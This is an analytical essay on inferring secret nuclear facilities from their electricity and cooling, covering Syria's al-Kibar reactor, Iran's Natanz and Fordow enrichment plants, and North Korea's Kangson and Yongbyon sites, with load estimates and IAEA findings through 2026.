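Syria told the inspectors that the building had been for missiles. It said the two pump houses worked in stages to lift river water to a civilian treatment plant about 5 km to the east. Syria also argued that the building could not have been a nuclear facility, because the area lacked sufficient, reliable electricity and large quantities of treated water, and the country had too few trained people.

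The IAEA based its conclusion about the water system on where the pipes went as well as on how much water the pumps could move. Before the raid, no pipe connected the pumping system's output to the treatment plant, which Syria said the pumps had always supplied. The system could supply the destroyed building, and a pipe led from the building back to the Euphrates. After the raid, Syria removed sections of that return pipe and laid a new, large-diameter pipe from the site pump house to the treatment plant.

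The agency also judged that the pumps could move enough water to remove 25 MW of heat, and noted that a missile building would not need a connection of that size. Ephraim Asculai, an Israeli nuclear specialist, argued that a system able to carry away 25 MW needs a source that produces 25 MW, and that Syria had named no such source.

Asculai's argument is strong if the water was for cooling, but pumping capacity alone does not establish that. A flow of 0.4 cubic metres a second is about 35,000 tonnes a day, enough for a town of roughly 170,000 people at 200 litres each. If the pumps had fed a water supply, there would be no missing heat source to explain. The return pipe makes a water supply much less likely, because a town or a farm uses up most of the water it takes, whereas a once-through cooling system sends it back. Together with the return pipe, the pumping capacity is a reasonable measure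 of how much heat the building's designers expected.

The inspectors saw buried high-voltage distribution lines, transformers and all the river pumps running. The IAEA calculated that the pumps alone drew a significant fraction of the power a reactor of this type would need, and concluded that the supply was "possibly sufficient". This addresses Syria's claim that there was too little power, but largely not its claim that the supply was unreliable, because pumps running on the day of a visit don't show how often the power failed. An unreliable supply would have made a reactor harder to run safely, but it would not show that nobody was building one.

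Syria's point about treated water depends on the cooling design. A reactor that ran purified water through its secondary circuit once and discarded it would need 35,000 tonnes a day. If river water did most of the cooling, the reactor would need clean water only for smaller jobs, such as filling a used-fuel pond or topping up a closed loop. The IAEA identified a treated-water connection at the site and judged that the whole arrangement could support the alleged reactor. The treatment plant, 5 km away, was evidence that treated water was available in the area.

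The agency had other reasons to suspect a reactor. Images taken soon after the bombing showed the remains of a large central hall, a cylindrical shield, heat-exchanger enclosures and a pond for spent fuel. Samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium, which Syria attributed to the Israeli missiles. The IAEA thought this unlikely, given the particles' form and distribution. Syrian organisations had also sought pumping equipment and large quantities of graphite and barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria said these were all for civilian, non-nuclear use.

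In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. It qualified its conclusion because evidence had been lost and Syria had refused to cooperate after the June 2008 visit. The agency's board then declared Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council.

### Kelley and the plant in the desert

Kelley accepted that the building had a large water supply but thought the IAEA had identified the wrong source. He raised this with the agency in 2010, before publishing in *Jane's Intelligence Review*, and it replied that it was not convinced. In 2015 he set out the argument in more detail in a paper, where he also wrote that US intelligence had only low confidence that the building was a reactor. According to President George W. Bush's memoir, however, US intelligence had high confidence that it was a reactor and low confidence that Syria had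 a weapons programme.

He thought the water could have come from the treatment plant in the desert, which Syria had said the pumps were for. The plant was already established in 2004, with mature trees around its edge, while the al-Kibar building was still under construction. Images from that year show the trace of a pipeline from the plant towards the building, and by 2007 the connection was clear. Kelley could find no other users of the plant's water. The plant had its own 5 km pipeline from the Euphrates, starting at a walled pumping station about 4.5 km south of the reactor, with guard houses at both entrances. This pipeline is missing from the IAEA's diagram.

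Kelley thought the treatment plant was a far better cooling supply than the new riverside pump house. The plant stood about 50 m above the reactor building, so its reservoirs could have fed the reactor by gravity for some time if the power failed. It also had settling ponds and buildings that looked suitable for filtering water. The pump house was 60 m below the reactor and would have sent silty river water uphill with no reservoir on the way. It had no fence or guard house, although it stood 25 m from a public road, and its pipe ran under the road and a railway. Kelley concluded that the pump house was at best a secondary supply.

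The lack of a reservoir at the pump house doesn't rule out a reactor of this design. Kelley warned that if the pumps stopped, cooling would stop immediately and the reactor might melt down, but an operator who shut the reactor down at once would have had more time than that suggests. After shutdown, the fuel of a 25 MWt reactor gives off about 1.5 MW at first and roughly 0.25 MW an hour later. A core of this type contains hundreds of tonnes of graphite, and if 300 tonnes absorbed all the heat from the first hour, its temperature would rise by only about 4 °C. The fuel would get hotter than the graphite if the blowers had also lost power, and a longer failure would still be dangerous.

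Many power stations pass river water through their condensers after little more than screening, and al-Kibar could have had a closed loop of clean water between the gas and the river. Silt would matter far more in a reactor that sent river water directly past its fuel. Kelley describes the IAEA's theory as a graphite reactor cooled by ordinary water, but the agency had written that the alleged reactor was gas-cooled. Lewis had similarly confused the gas and water circuits in 2007.

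The missing fence proves little, because a guarded pump house beside a public road would have drawn attention, and Tarmiya had no security fence either.

His discovery about the older pipeline is harder to dismiss, but it weakens Syria's account more than the IAEA's. If the treatment plant already had a secure pumping station and its own line to the Euphrates, it had no obvious need for two more pump houses at al-Kibar. For Syria's explanation to hold, Syria must have built a second supply and left it unconnected until after the raid. Both supplies fit the IAEA's explanation, since the river could have provided most of the cooling water and the treatment plant the purer water. The agency had marked a line between the treatment plant and the building, and took it to be a small-diameter pipe for treated water, an electrical connection or both. Builders would also have needed clean water for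 concrete, which could explain why a pipeline was there as early as 2004.

Supplying the full 0.4 cubic metres a second through Kelley's arrangement would have taken roughly twice as much electricity, because water had to rise about 110 m to reach the treatment plant, instead of 60 m. His paper doesn't discuss the return pipe, which is compatible with either source, since water from the treatment plant would also have needed a way out of the building.

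Kelley then used the treatment plant's design as a clue, searching Syria's rivers and major cities for others like it. He found a nearly identical plant at Tibni, 10 km from the first plant's pumping station. It served a salt mine whose output had fallen sharply since the raid. He proposed that Syria had probably buried the debris from al-Kibar at the mine, and that in the worst case the mine concealed another industrial facility. Shared drawings had helped coalition analysts connect Ash Sharqat with Tarmiya in 1991. But the two treatment plants may match only because the government bought the same design twice, and a salt mine can need water for ordinary reasons.

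Finally, Kelley objected that inspectors had found few graphite particles, although bombing a graphite reactor should have scattered tons of the material, and that no concrete sample contained barite. He also wrote that the graphite was not of reactor grade, but the IAEA had reported that the particles were too small for an analysis of their purity. He called for an independent scientific review and for a team of engineers to visit both al-Kibar and Tibni if the area ever came into safe hands.

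### The excavation of 2026

After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government agreed to admit inspectors, and on 17 July 2026 it told the IAEA about a nuclear site that the old government had never declared. Grossi and a team of senior inspectors travelled to Syria in mid-August and saw excavation under way at al-Kibar, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). Inspectors returned on 29 August to check the excavation's progress.

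The IAEA sent its findings to member states on 1 September in a confidential report, which journalists obtained. Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) quotes the central passage, in which the agency confirmed from the inspectors' observations that the newly uncovered cooling infrastructure was "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor". That went further than the 2011 assessment, which had relied on old images and on pipes that Syria had partly rearranged. The wording still means only that the infrastructure fits a reactor, since other large industrial plants also use pumps and buried pipes.

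The fuel was stronger evidence. At the newly declared site, inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, some 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods and the rest in scrap and waste, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. The 55 tonnes is close to a full load for the reactor. The IAEA had estimated in 2011 that the core had 843 fuel channels. If each held ten rods of about 6.2 kg, as at Yongbyon, a full load would contain about 52 tonnes of uranium. The IAEA also listed a plant where Syria had made the fuel.

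Reuters' *IAEA board draws line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026) reports that on 9 September the IAEA's board adopted by consensus a resolution finding that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. Albright's institute objected that the report had not described the full scope of the project or North Korea's part in it. Grossi said the board had not asked him to investigate the North Korean connection further.

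The findings settle the main question Kelley raised, whether there was a reactor at al-Kibar. His doubts about graphite, barite and steel no longer affect the answer, although the published passages do not explain why inspectors found so little graphite in 2008. The visits partly met his request for an inspection by engineers, but the IAEA's own staff carried them out, and no one has independently reviewed the earlier sampling.

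It is still unclear whether the riverside pump house was the main water supply, as the IAEA had assessed, or a secondary one, as Kelley believed. The passages that journalists have quoted mention cooling infrastructure but do not describe the pipes, their diameters or the treatment plant. Kelley's suspicion about Tibni is also unresolved. Syria did have another hidden nuclear site, but the IAEA has not disclosed its location. Inspectors visited two further places on 19 August and found no nuclear material or equipment, but they were still waiting for the results of environmental samples.

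The excavation could settle the question of the water supply by showing how wide the pipe from the treatment plant is. The plant is about 5 km from the reactor building and 50 m above it, so a smooth pipe half a metre across could carry the full 0.4 cubic metres a second by gravity. A 20 cm pipe could carry only about a tenth as much. A large pipe would support Kelley's view that the plant provided the main cooling, while a small one would fit the IAEA's view that the plant supplied treated water for lesser uses. The agency has said it will keep monitoring the site as the digging continues.

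## 2002–2019: Iran's centrifuge halls on the national grid

Iran's two main enrichment plants, Natanz and Fordow, use gas centrifuges, the enrichment method that needs the least electricity. Natanz, in the centre of the country, became public in 2002, and Fordow, inside a mountain about 20 km north of Qom, in 2009. Like the reactor at al-Kibar, neither plant was running when outsiders exposed it, so there was almost no electrical load or heat to detect. Even when running, both plants used too little power to need the kind of heavy supply line that might have given away Tarmiya.

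### Estimating the load

The best documented date for an estimate is 2 November 2009, when Iran was feeding uranium hexafluoride into 3,936 centrifuges at Natanz and had installed another 4,756, all IR-1s, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009). In 2006 the head of Iran's nuclear organisation had described the IR-1 as 1.8 m long, with a rotor wall moving at 350 metres a second. As Arms Control Wonk (2006) pointed out, that matches the P-1, an early Pakistani design that delivers 1 to 3 SWU a year.

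One estimate, based on this output of 1 SWU a year and 100 kWh per SWU, gives an average draw of about 11 watts per machine. The other is based on the motor. *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007), a Princeton study, uses 200 watts for the P-2, a faster Pakistani machine that delivers 5 SWU a year. It takes the 200-watt figure from a report by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2004).

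The two inputs are inconsistent, because a 200-watt machine uses 1,752 kWh a year, which for a P-2 is 350 kWh per SWU, while Habib elsewhere gives about 100. For an IR-1, 200 watts is probably too high, since its slower rotor should lose less energy to friction. The 11 watts is probably too low, because an inefficient machine keeps using power while it separates very little.

The IR-1s were inefficient, as Iran's production figures show. Iran estimated that in the 346 days to 30 October 2009 it fed 10,395 kg of uranium hexafluoride into the cascades and collected 924 kg of enriched product. If the product averaged 3.5 per cent uranium-235, the separative work formula gives about 2,100 SWU, or 0.6 SWU a year for each of the 3,936 machines. At that rate, the whole plant did less than half the separative work in a year needed to make one bomb's worth of uranium from natural feed. An analyst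 who knew the plant's exact electricity use and divided it by a textbook value for electricity per SWU would have overestimated its output.

A centrifuge plant's support systems also use power. Frequency converters raise the grid's alternating current to the much higher frequency that the motors need. Ovens heat the uranium hexafluoride to feed it into the cascades as a gas, cold traps freeze it again, and chillers and fans remove the heat. The upper estimates in the table assume that these systems use as much power as the motors. The lower estimates count only the 11 watts.

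| Plant and date | Centrifuges | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, November 2009, machines being fed | 3,936 | 45 kW | 1.6 MW |
| Natanz, November 2009, all installed | 8,692 | 100 kW | 3.5 MW |
| Natanz, planned size | 48,000 | 0.55 MW | 19 MW |
| Fordow, planned size | about 3,000 | 34 kW | 1.2 MW |
| Fordow, early 2014, operating | 696 | 8 kW | 0.3 MW |

Natanz's actual load in late 2009 was probably between a few hundred kilowatts and two megawatts. Some of the installed centrifuges were idle, but 12 cascades under vacuum may have been spinning without gas.

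These loads are small for a national grid. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran* gives the country's generation in 2023 as 385 billion kWh, an average of 44,000 MW. The upper estimate of 3.5 MW for Natanz is 0.008 per cent of that. Even if the grid had been only half as large in 2009, the share would have been under 0.02 per cent, compared with the 0.9 per cent of American electricity that Oak Ridge used in 1945.

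These loads are also small by industrial standards. A cement works that makes a million tonnes a year at a typical 100 kWh a tonne averages about 11 MW, roughly three times the upper estimate for Natanz in 2009, and Iran has dozens of cement works. Natanz would have used more power than one such works only with its full 48,000 machines, and only at the upper estimate. Fordow at its planned size would have used at most about as much as a modest factory.

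### Lines, transformers and chillers

The Natanz and Fordow plants both drew power from outside lines. In September 2012 Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, then head of Iran's nuclear organisation, told the IAEA's annual conference that explosives had cut the lines from Qom to Fordow on 17 August, according to DW's *Iran suggests sabotage at IAEA* (2012). The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran says saboteurs cut power to nuclear site* reports that he said "the same act" had hit the lines to Natanz, but gives no date.

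Abbasi-Davani added that cutting the power is one way to break centrifuges. A fast rotor that loses its drive slows down through speeds at which it vibrates strongly, and many rotors stopping at once can wreck a cascade. A centrifuge plant therefore needs a reliable supply more than a large one. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, lists a substation, a main power supply building, an emergency supply and back-up generators among the equipment Israel destroyed at Natanz in June 2025. According to the Gulf Times (2012), Iran said the 2012 explosion did no damage at Fordow. If so, Fordow probably had back-up power too, or its machines ran down safely.

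IAEA inspectors first entered Fordow on 26 October 2009. Iran had installed centrifuge mounting pads, gas and water pipes, and electrical cables and cabinets, but had not connected them or brought in any centrifuges. It had also put up a utilities building with transformers and water chillers.

Chillers suit a plant inside a mountain because water carries heat through a much smaller opening than air does. Suppose that 3,000 centrifuges gave off 200 watts each, or 600 kW in all. Fans would have to move about 50 cubic metres of air a second to remove that heat if the air warmed by 10 °C, and at 5 metres a second that needs a 10-square-metre shaft. Chilled water warmed by 5 °C would remove the same heat at 29 litres a second, through a pipe about 15 cm across. The chillers then release this heat outdoors along with the heat from their own motors, perhaps 800 kW in total. That is too little to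 stand out on a satellite's thermal image, where even much larger centrifuge plants at Almelo and Gronau had not shown up.

KVIA, an American television station, reports that in 2009 Iran had finished a large support building outside the tunnels and was digging what experts believe to be a ventilation shaft. Any deep tunnel where people work needs one, so a shaft does not distinguish an enrichment plant from a command bunker or a missile store.

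### The support area in the nuclear archive

In early 2018 Israel seized a large collection of Iranian documents in Tehran, usually called the nuclear archive. In *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, Albright, Pabian and Stricker (2019) describe a picture from the archive that shows the support facilities of a centrifuge plant code-named Al Ghadir. They matched the buildings to satellite images of the area beside Fordow and dated the picture to 2004 or earlier. By mid-2004 construction of the support area was well advanced, and images from June show two covered tunnel entrances.

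Iran therefore planned surface buildings to serve the underground plant years before anybody identified the plant. Albright and colleagues use the picture to locate and date the project, not to estimate its power or cooling. The support area, up the road from the tunnels, did not remain purely an enrichment site. Iran Watch notes that Iran later used buildings there for a vacuum technology centre and a materials research centre.

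The archive's tunnel drawings are more useful for estimating the load, because they show how many machines would fit. The main hall is 250 m long and 13 m wide. One early layout has 18 cascades. Albright and colleagues estimate that each would hold about 168 centrifuges, or 3,024 in total. Iran told the IAEA in 2009 that it planned 16 cascades and about 3,000 machines.

Another document in the archive puts Fordow's output at about 30 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. The plant would have started from uranium enriched to about 3 per cent. Habib calculates that making 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium from 4.4 per cent feed takes about 1,500 SWU, compared with 4,750 from natural uranium. Each IR-1 at Natanz was achieving 0.6 SWU a year, so producing 1,500 SWU in a year would take about 2,500 of them, close to the number Iran planned.

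Better machines would shrink the plant and its load further. By Habib's figures, 300 P-2 centrifuges could do the 1,500 SWU, drawing about 60 kW. If the operators discarded uranium still enriched to 2 per cent, 160 would be enough, drawing 32 kW, though the plant would use nearly 70 per cent more feed. The earlier steps would use power and space at Natanz, in a plant that the IAEA already inspected.

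### How the two plants came to light

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed a secret heavy-water site at Arak in August 2002, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Iran's Main Nuclear Facilities*. Albright's institute confirmed it that December from satellite images. The same group also revealed Natanz, which Habib cites as proof that satellite images need other information to show where to look, since the images were useful only after the group had identified the location. Neither source explains how the group learned of the sites.

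In 2002, Natanz needed electricity only for construction. The main plant began enriching uranium in February 2007, more than four years after the group's disclosure, so no cascades there were yet drawing power or heating cooling water. A substation under construction might have been visible, but a site for several large factories would also have needed one.

Fordow took longer to expose, and much more of the evidence is public. According to Albright and colleagues, Britain, France, Israel and the United States had known of the site for years but could not agree on what it was for. In late 2007 one of them noticed new work there on satellite images and grew more suspicious. Another used this finding to obtain further information, probably from human sources. By early 2009 all four were confident that Iran was building a centrifuge plant. They were convinced by evidence of equipment inside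 the mountain, such as cascade pipework and measuring instruments.

Iran had agreed in 2003 to declare any new plant as soon as it decided to build one, but it told the IAEA about Fordow only in a letter of 21 September 2009. Four days later the American, French and British leaders revealed the plant publicly. IAEA officials then told Iran that several governments had supplied extensive details of the design, which matched what the inspectors had found. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* adds that the plant's size agreed with an American assessment that officials had described in September, before any inspector entered. Power measurements could not have produced that assessment, because estimates of the load of 3,000 IR-1 centrifuges range from 34 kW to 1.2 MW.

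Outside analysts who had only images did much worse. On the day of the announcement, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Imagery of Two Possible Sites of the Qom Enrichment Facility* (2009) proposed two candidates 30 to 40 km from Qom, both tunnels in military compounds. Four days later Brannan (2009), in *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-purposed*, concluded that Fordow had begun as one of the Iranian military's many tunnel complexes and had changed purpose after March 2005. The archive later showed that the military had planned Fordow as an enrichment plant from the start. Brannan had read the excavation correctly, but it could have served either purpose.

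One published reading did involve power. *Qom (Ghom)*, a page on the GlobalSecurity reference site, argues that two structures resembling tunnel entrances in a January 2009 satellite image were possibly or probably part of a power station, because a plant would hardly need four or more large vehicle entrances. The structures replaced two buildings visible in 2005, which are probably the two covered entrances that Albright and colleagues identify. The archive's drawings match those entrances, so the power station was most likely a misreading. Even if correct, the reading would have shown only that someone in the tunnels used electricity.

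Construction drew attention to the site, and information from inside the project showed what it was. The IAEA had images of construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and had reportedly known of the site for years without being able to tell what was in the tunnels. In none of these accounts did the plant's transformers or chillers lead anyone to find or identify it. An intelligence service may have seen the utilities building going up and taken it as evidence of a factory rather than a bunker, and the design information that governments gave the IAEA may also have covered the cooling system.

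### Listening for the motors

In his study, Habib looked for a signature that a centrifuge plant could not avoid. He noted that sampling the air for uranium works poorly because the gas in a centrifuge plant is below atmospheric pressure, so any leak draws air in. But every centrifuge has a motor, and the alternating current in the motor's coils creates a magnetic field outside the motor that alternates at the same frequency.

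A P-2 rotor turns about 1,000 times a second. With eight magnetic poles for each phase of its supply, the motor needs current at 4,000 cycles a second (4 kHz), far above the 50 cycles of Iran's grid. At this frequency, any receiver within a few kilometres is in the motor's near field, where the strength falls with the cube of the distance:

B = μ₀ × N × m × √n / (2π × R³)

B is the magnetic field at a distance R, μ₀ a physical constant, N the number of turns in the coils, m the magnetic strength of a single turn and n the number of motors. The square root appears because Habib assumed the motors are out of step with one another, so their fields partly cancel.

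Habib tested the formula for a single motor on a small computer fan. Between 14 and 28 cm away, the measured field fell as the 2.9th power of distance, compared with a predicted third power. The field's strength implied about 600 turns of wire, and Habib counted between 550 and 650 when he took the motor apart. This supports the physics, but only at distances thousands of times shorter than those that matter.

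For 1,000 P-2s with 1,000 turns each, the formula gives 12 billionths of a tesla at 10 m and 1.6 femtotesla (million-billionths of a tesla) at 2 km. The receiver has to pick this out from background noise, which at 4 kHz comes mainly from lightning around the world. Habib used published measurements from California and Colorado, and assumed a filter that passes a 40 Hz band and a circuit that lowers the noise tenfold by clipping the sharp peaks of lightning pulses. He concluded that the signal would have to reach 1.3 femtotesla at the quieter site and 13 at the noisier one.

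| Centrifuges | No metal casing | 10 mm of aluminium | 50 mm of aluminium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.65–1.4 km | 40–100 m | under 10 m |
| 1,000 | 1–2.1 km | 70–150 m | under 10 m |
| 10,000 | 1.4–3.1 km | 100–220 m | under 10 m |

The field grows with the square root of the number of motors and falls with the cube of the distance, so ten times as many centrifuges extend the range by less than half. The assumption about phase matters more. If a common supply kept 1,000 motors in step and their fields added up fully, the range would roughly triple.

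The casing matters most. In aluminium, an alternating field at 4 kHz falls to 37 per cent of its strength every 1.25 mm, so 10 mm weaken it by a factor of about 3,000 and 50 mm leave almost nothing. Habib based the thicker case on aluminium tubes that North Korea had ordered. His photograph of the centrifuges at Natanz shows them in metal housings, so the ranges for uncased centrifuges probably don't apply to Iran's plants.

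Burial weakens the field less than metal does. Habib calculates that 36 m of wet soil reduces the field to 37 per cent of its strength, although his own formula and values give about 25 m. Either thickness would shorten the detection range by a little over a quarter. Dry soil and concrete weaken the field less than wet soil.

Habib also tried to detect a motor through the power line. He ran a small 400 Hz motor from a frequency converter and connected an oscilloscope to the supply about 60 cm away. He found no peak at 400 Hz. The converter did raise the noise across a broad band, roughly doubling it in places, but converters in ordinary pumps, lifts and machine tools raise it too. A test with one small motor is a limited guide to a plant with thousands. Still, the signal was hard to recognise even at that distance, and on a real grid many other customers would add noise.

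Even without casings, the method could not search a country. If each reading covered a circle 2.1 km in radius, surveying Iran's 1.6 million square kilometres would take well over 100,000 readings, and at 150 m it would take more than 20 million. Habib concluded that long-range detection was impossible but that the method might work close to a plant. An inspector who already suspected a building could use it from the street if the rotors had thin housings and were spinning. Habib suggested recording for longer to better separate a steady tone from noise. He estimated that a motor twice as large and powerful, together with noise ten times lower, would extend the range for 1,000 machines behind 10 mm of aluminium to only about 1 km.

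### A small load on a large grid

A secret plant could also generate its own electricity. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that a single diesel generator could power a centrifuge plant that makes enough material for one bomb a year. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), he writes that the plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and might cost as little as $20 million.

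But generators leave traces too. At about a quarter of a litre of diesel per kWh, a 200 kW plant would burn about 440,000 litres a year, or a 30,000-litre tanker load every 25 days. Supplying the 3.5 MW upper estimate for Natanz would take about five tankers a week, and the generators would give off another 5 MW of heat through their exhausts and radiators. One tanker a month would attract little notice, but five a week to a remote valley, all year, would be much harder to explain. Iran used generators at Natanz only as a backup.

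When an enrichment plant draws power from the grid, the fuel deliveries and waste heat from generating that power occur at power stations that also serve other customers, and the plant's demand is hard to distinguish from theirs. Based on the World Nuclear Association's figure of about 3,700 kWh a person a year, a city of a million people such as Qom would average about 420 MW. Fordow's demand, at the upper estimate, would add 0.3 per cent, less than the city's demand changes from one hour to the next. To detect it, an analyst would need readings from the line that supplies the site, and in Iran the state controls both the grid and the nuclear programme.

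Charles Reeves could ask what else the power stations that fed the atomic sites in the Urals were for. A power line from Qom to a military compound doesn't prompt that question, because barracks and workshops need electricity too. The line was plain enough for saboteurs to cut in 2012, but it didn't show what the power was used for.

The advantage depends on scale. Once a plant needs its own high-voltage line and a substation of 100 MW or more, as Tarmiya did, connecting it to the grid only moves the conspicuous equipment to the other end of the line. Natanz would have needed at most 19 MW with all 48,000 planned centrifuges, no more than a large factory uses.

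## 2018–2026: power and cooling equipment as evidence at centrifuge sites

Centrifuge plants use too little electricity for anyone to find them by searching a grid. Since about 2018, analysts have therefore mostly used power and cooling to assess buildings they already knew or suspected. They wanted to know whether certain halls in North Korea held centrifuges, and whether the centrifuges at Natanz in Iran could have survived losing power.

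The same equipment is much more useful as evidence when other information has already narrowed the search. Suppose one in 20,000 of a country's large buildings is an enrichment plant, and a certain arrangement of transformers and coolers is ten times as common at enrichment plants as elsewhere. Seeing it at a building picked at random raises the chance that the building is an enrichment plant from 1 in 20,000 to only about 1 in 2,000. If a spy's tip has already raised the chance to 50%, seeing the arrangement raises it to about 91%.

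### The dispute over Kangson

Kangson, an industrial complex near Pyongyang, became publicly known in 2018. Intelligence agencies suspected it of secretly enriching uranium for warheads, according to *IAEA*, a June 2024 article in The Asia Business Daily. North Korea had expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, so the agency had to judge the site from satellite images and published material.

The case that Kangson was an enrichment site rested partly on Grossi's statement in 2024 that its infrastructure shared characteristics with that of the enrichment plant at Yongbyon. The comparison was useful because North Korea had shown the Yongbyon plant to an American delegation in 2010, so its purpose was known. Builders were also adding an annex to Kangson's main building.

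Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, disagreed. In a 2020 article for 38 North, he argued that Kangson looked more like a factory for centrifuge components than a plant that ran centrifuges. Power and cooling equipment is poor evidence for choosing between the two, because a component factory also has transformers and air-conditioning units. Machinists need precise tools and a steady temperature to make rotors and bearings to very fine tolerances, and their workshop could easily draw as many kilowatts as a hall of centrifuges.

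A factory and a centrifuge plant should differ in when they use power. A factory's load usually follows its shifts, while cascades run day and night for months. Coolers running at 3 a.m. in January would therefore suggest enrichment, but an ordinary daytime photograph cannot show that. Beyond Parallel's mixed results at Yongbyon's known enrichment plant suggest that free thermal images would not have helped much either. A centrifuge plant also needs emergency power for the whole hall, because a sudden stop can break the rotors.

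Photographs from inside a plant did more to settle the matter. In September 2024 North Korean state media published pictures of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, among rows of centrifuges. Grossi told the IAEA's board in November that the cascades were consistent with the structure of Kangson's main building and its new annex. By June 2025 he was calling the site "the Kangson enrichment plant" without qualification, though 38 North still called it suspected. Matching the pictures to Kangson is an inference, since North Korea gave no location and chose what to show. But an enrichment plant at Kangson would explain both the interior and the exterior, and a component factory would not need working cascades on that scale.

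### A new building at Yongbyon

On 9 June 2025 Grossi told the board that the IAEA was monitoring a new building at Yongbyon with "dimensions and features similar to the Kangson enrichment plant". Lewis and Lair, in *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*, matched his description to a construction site they were already watching. They measured a central hall about 95 m long and 24 m wide, and thought its size and features justified the agency's attention. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) also found that commercial images appeared to support the IAEA's assessment. In August the agency reported that construction had begun in December 2024 and that the exterior was complete in May, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns*.

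This reasoning had a weakness. The IAEA had compared Kangson with Yongbyon's first plant and was now comparing the new building with Kangson. If Kangson had turned out to be a component factory, the new building might have been one too.

At the new North Korean building, the power and cooling equipment arrived after the walls were up. Kurs' *IAEA discovers new uranium enrichment facility in North Korea*, a Ukrainian summary of Korean press coverage, lists power supply systems, emergency generators and cooling equipment. In April 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies also saw generators, fuel tanks and cooling units in satellite images, according to Euronews (2026). Grossi said that month that the building's external features pointed to a significant increase in enrichment capacity, though he admitted that the increase was not easy to calculate without a visit. He had again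 told the board that the building was similar to Kangson, according to Cyprus Mail's *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity* (2026).

The generators are more informative than the coolers. Almost any modern industrial hall has cooling, but an owner who installs enough backup generators to power a whole building has equipment that must not lose power. Hospitals and data centres have such equipment too, but a new hall inside a closed nuclear centre is unlikely to be either. Early in 2026 the IAEA saw signs that part of the cooling system was running. The first cascades could have been spinning, but technicians also need a steady temperature while they install and test machines.

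The IAEA concluded in a report dated 28 August 2026 that the enrichment plant Kim had visited in June was Yongbyon's second, with cascades on two floors and room for up to 28 cascades, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*. The agency compared the official photographs with satellite images taken during the new hall's construction, which showed the inside of the building before the roof covered it.

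Lewis and Lair's dimensions give a rough idea of the power load. If both floors are as large as the central hall, together they cover about 4,600 square metres. At one square metre per centrifuge, the spacing at Natanz, the building could hold about 4,600 machines, or some 160 in each cascade, close to the 174 in a typical Iranian cascade. At Habib's 200 watts per machine, plus as much again for support systems, the plant would need about 1.8 MW. A few transformers and a row of chillers would be enough, and they would look ordinary on a factory.

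The IAEA did not estimate how much weapon-grade uranium the plant could make, because it did not know how many machines each cascade held or how well they worked. A better rotor can multiply a plant's output with little change to the coolers outside.

The IAEA found indications that enrichment had begun in Kangson's annex in January 2026. Grossi said in November that North Korea had also started extending Yongbyon's original enrichment plant in mid-September and finished the exterior by late October, according to AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

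Cooling can give much more direct evidence when a facility produces a lot of heat, as a reactor at the same site does. In late 2023 the IAEA (2023) observed a strong flow of water from the cooling system of Yongbyon's new light-water reactor, and then found that the water was warm. It took the warmth as an indication that the reactor had reached criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction), but it has no comparable sign for a centrifuge hall.

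### The Natanz blackout of April 2021

A power failure at a known centrifuge plant can be evidence of damage inside it. On 11 April 2021, Natanz lost power. Explosives appear to have destroyed the main distribution equipment, according to The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power*, and the emergency supply also failed. Iran blamed Israel, and Israeli and American sources told reporters that Israel was responsible. Some Israeli media reported a cyberattack without giving supporting details.

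Albright told The Intercept that if only the outside power fails, the emergency system keeps the centrifuges spinning, but if both fail, the frequency converters can no longer control the motors. Operators normally slow an IR-1 in stages and wait for it to settle at each one. Without those pauses, the rotor can vibrate so strongly that it scrapes the casing a few millimetres away and breaks up. Heinonen added that the fragments and metal dust can enter the pipes between machines and destroy other centrifuges, so workers may have to replace the piping too.

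Iran first said that the plant had suffered no damage, but later acknowledged that centrifuges were among the equipment damaged. Technicians cannot see most of this damage until they remove a centrifuge's outer casing, which may partly explain why Iran's account changed. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's nuclear organisation, said that only IR-1 centrifuges had broken. Natanz had about 6,000 IR-1s and 1,000 of the more productive IR-2m.

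Press reports put the delay at nine months, while Salehi insisted that enrichment had not stopped. Heinonen thought that Iran could replace a transformer within weeks but would need about six months to recover its capacity with new cascades. He calculated that 1,500 IR-2m machines could do the work of all the IR-1s, since each IR-2m was four times as powerful as an IR-1. Outsiders were therefore unsure whether Iran had lost a few cascades or most of the plant, even though the blackout was confirmed, its mechanism was known and the government had admitted damage.

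### Inferring damage from a destroyed substation, June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israeli aircraft bombed Natanz, destroying the above-ground pilot plant and the site's electrical equipment, including the emergency generators. Albright and Faragasso's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* reports that more than 18,400 centrifuges stood in the underground plant nearby. Inspectors could not visit the site.

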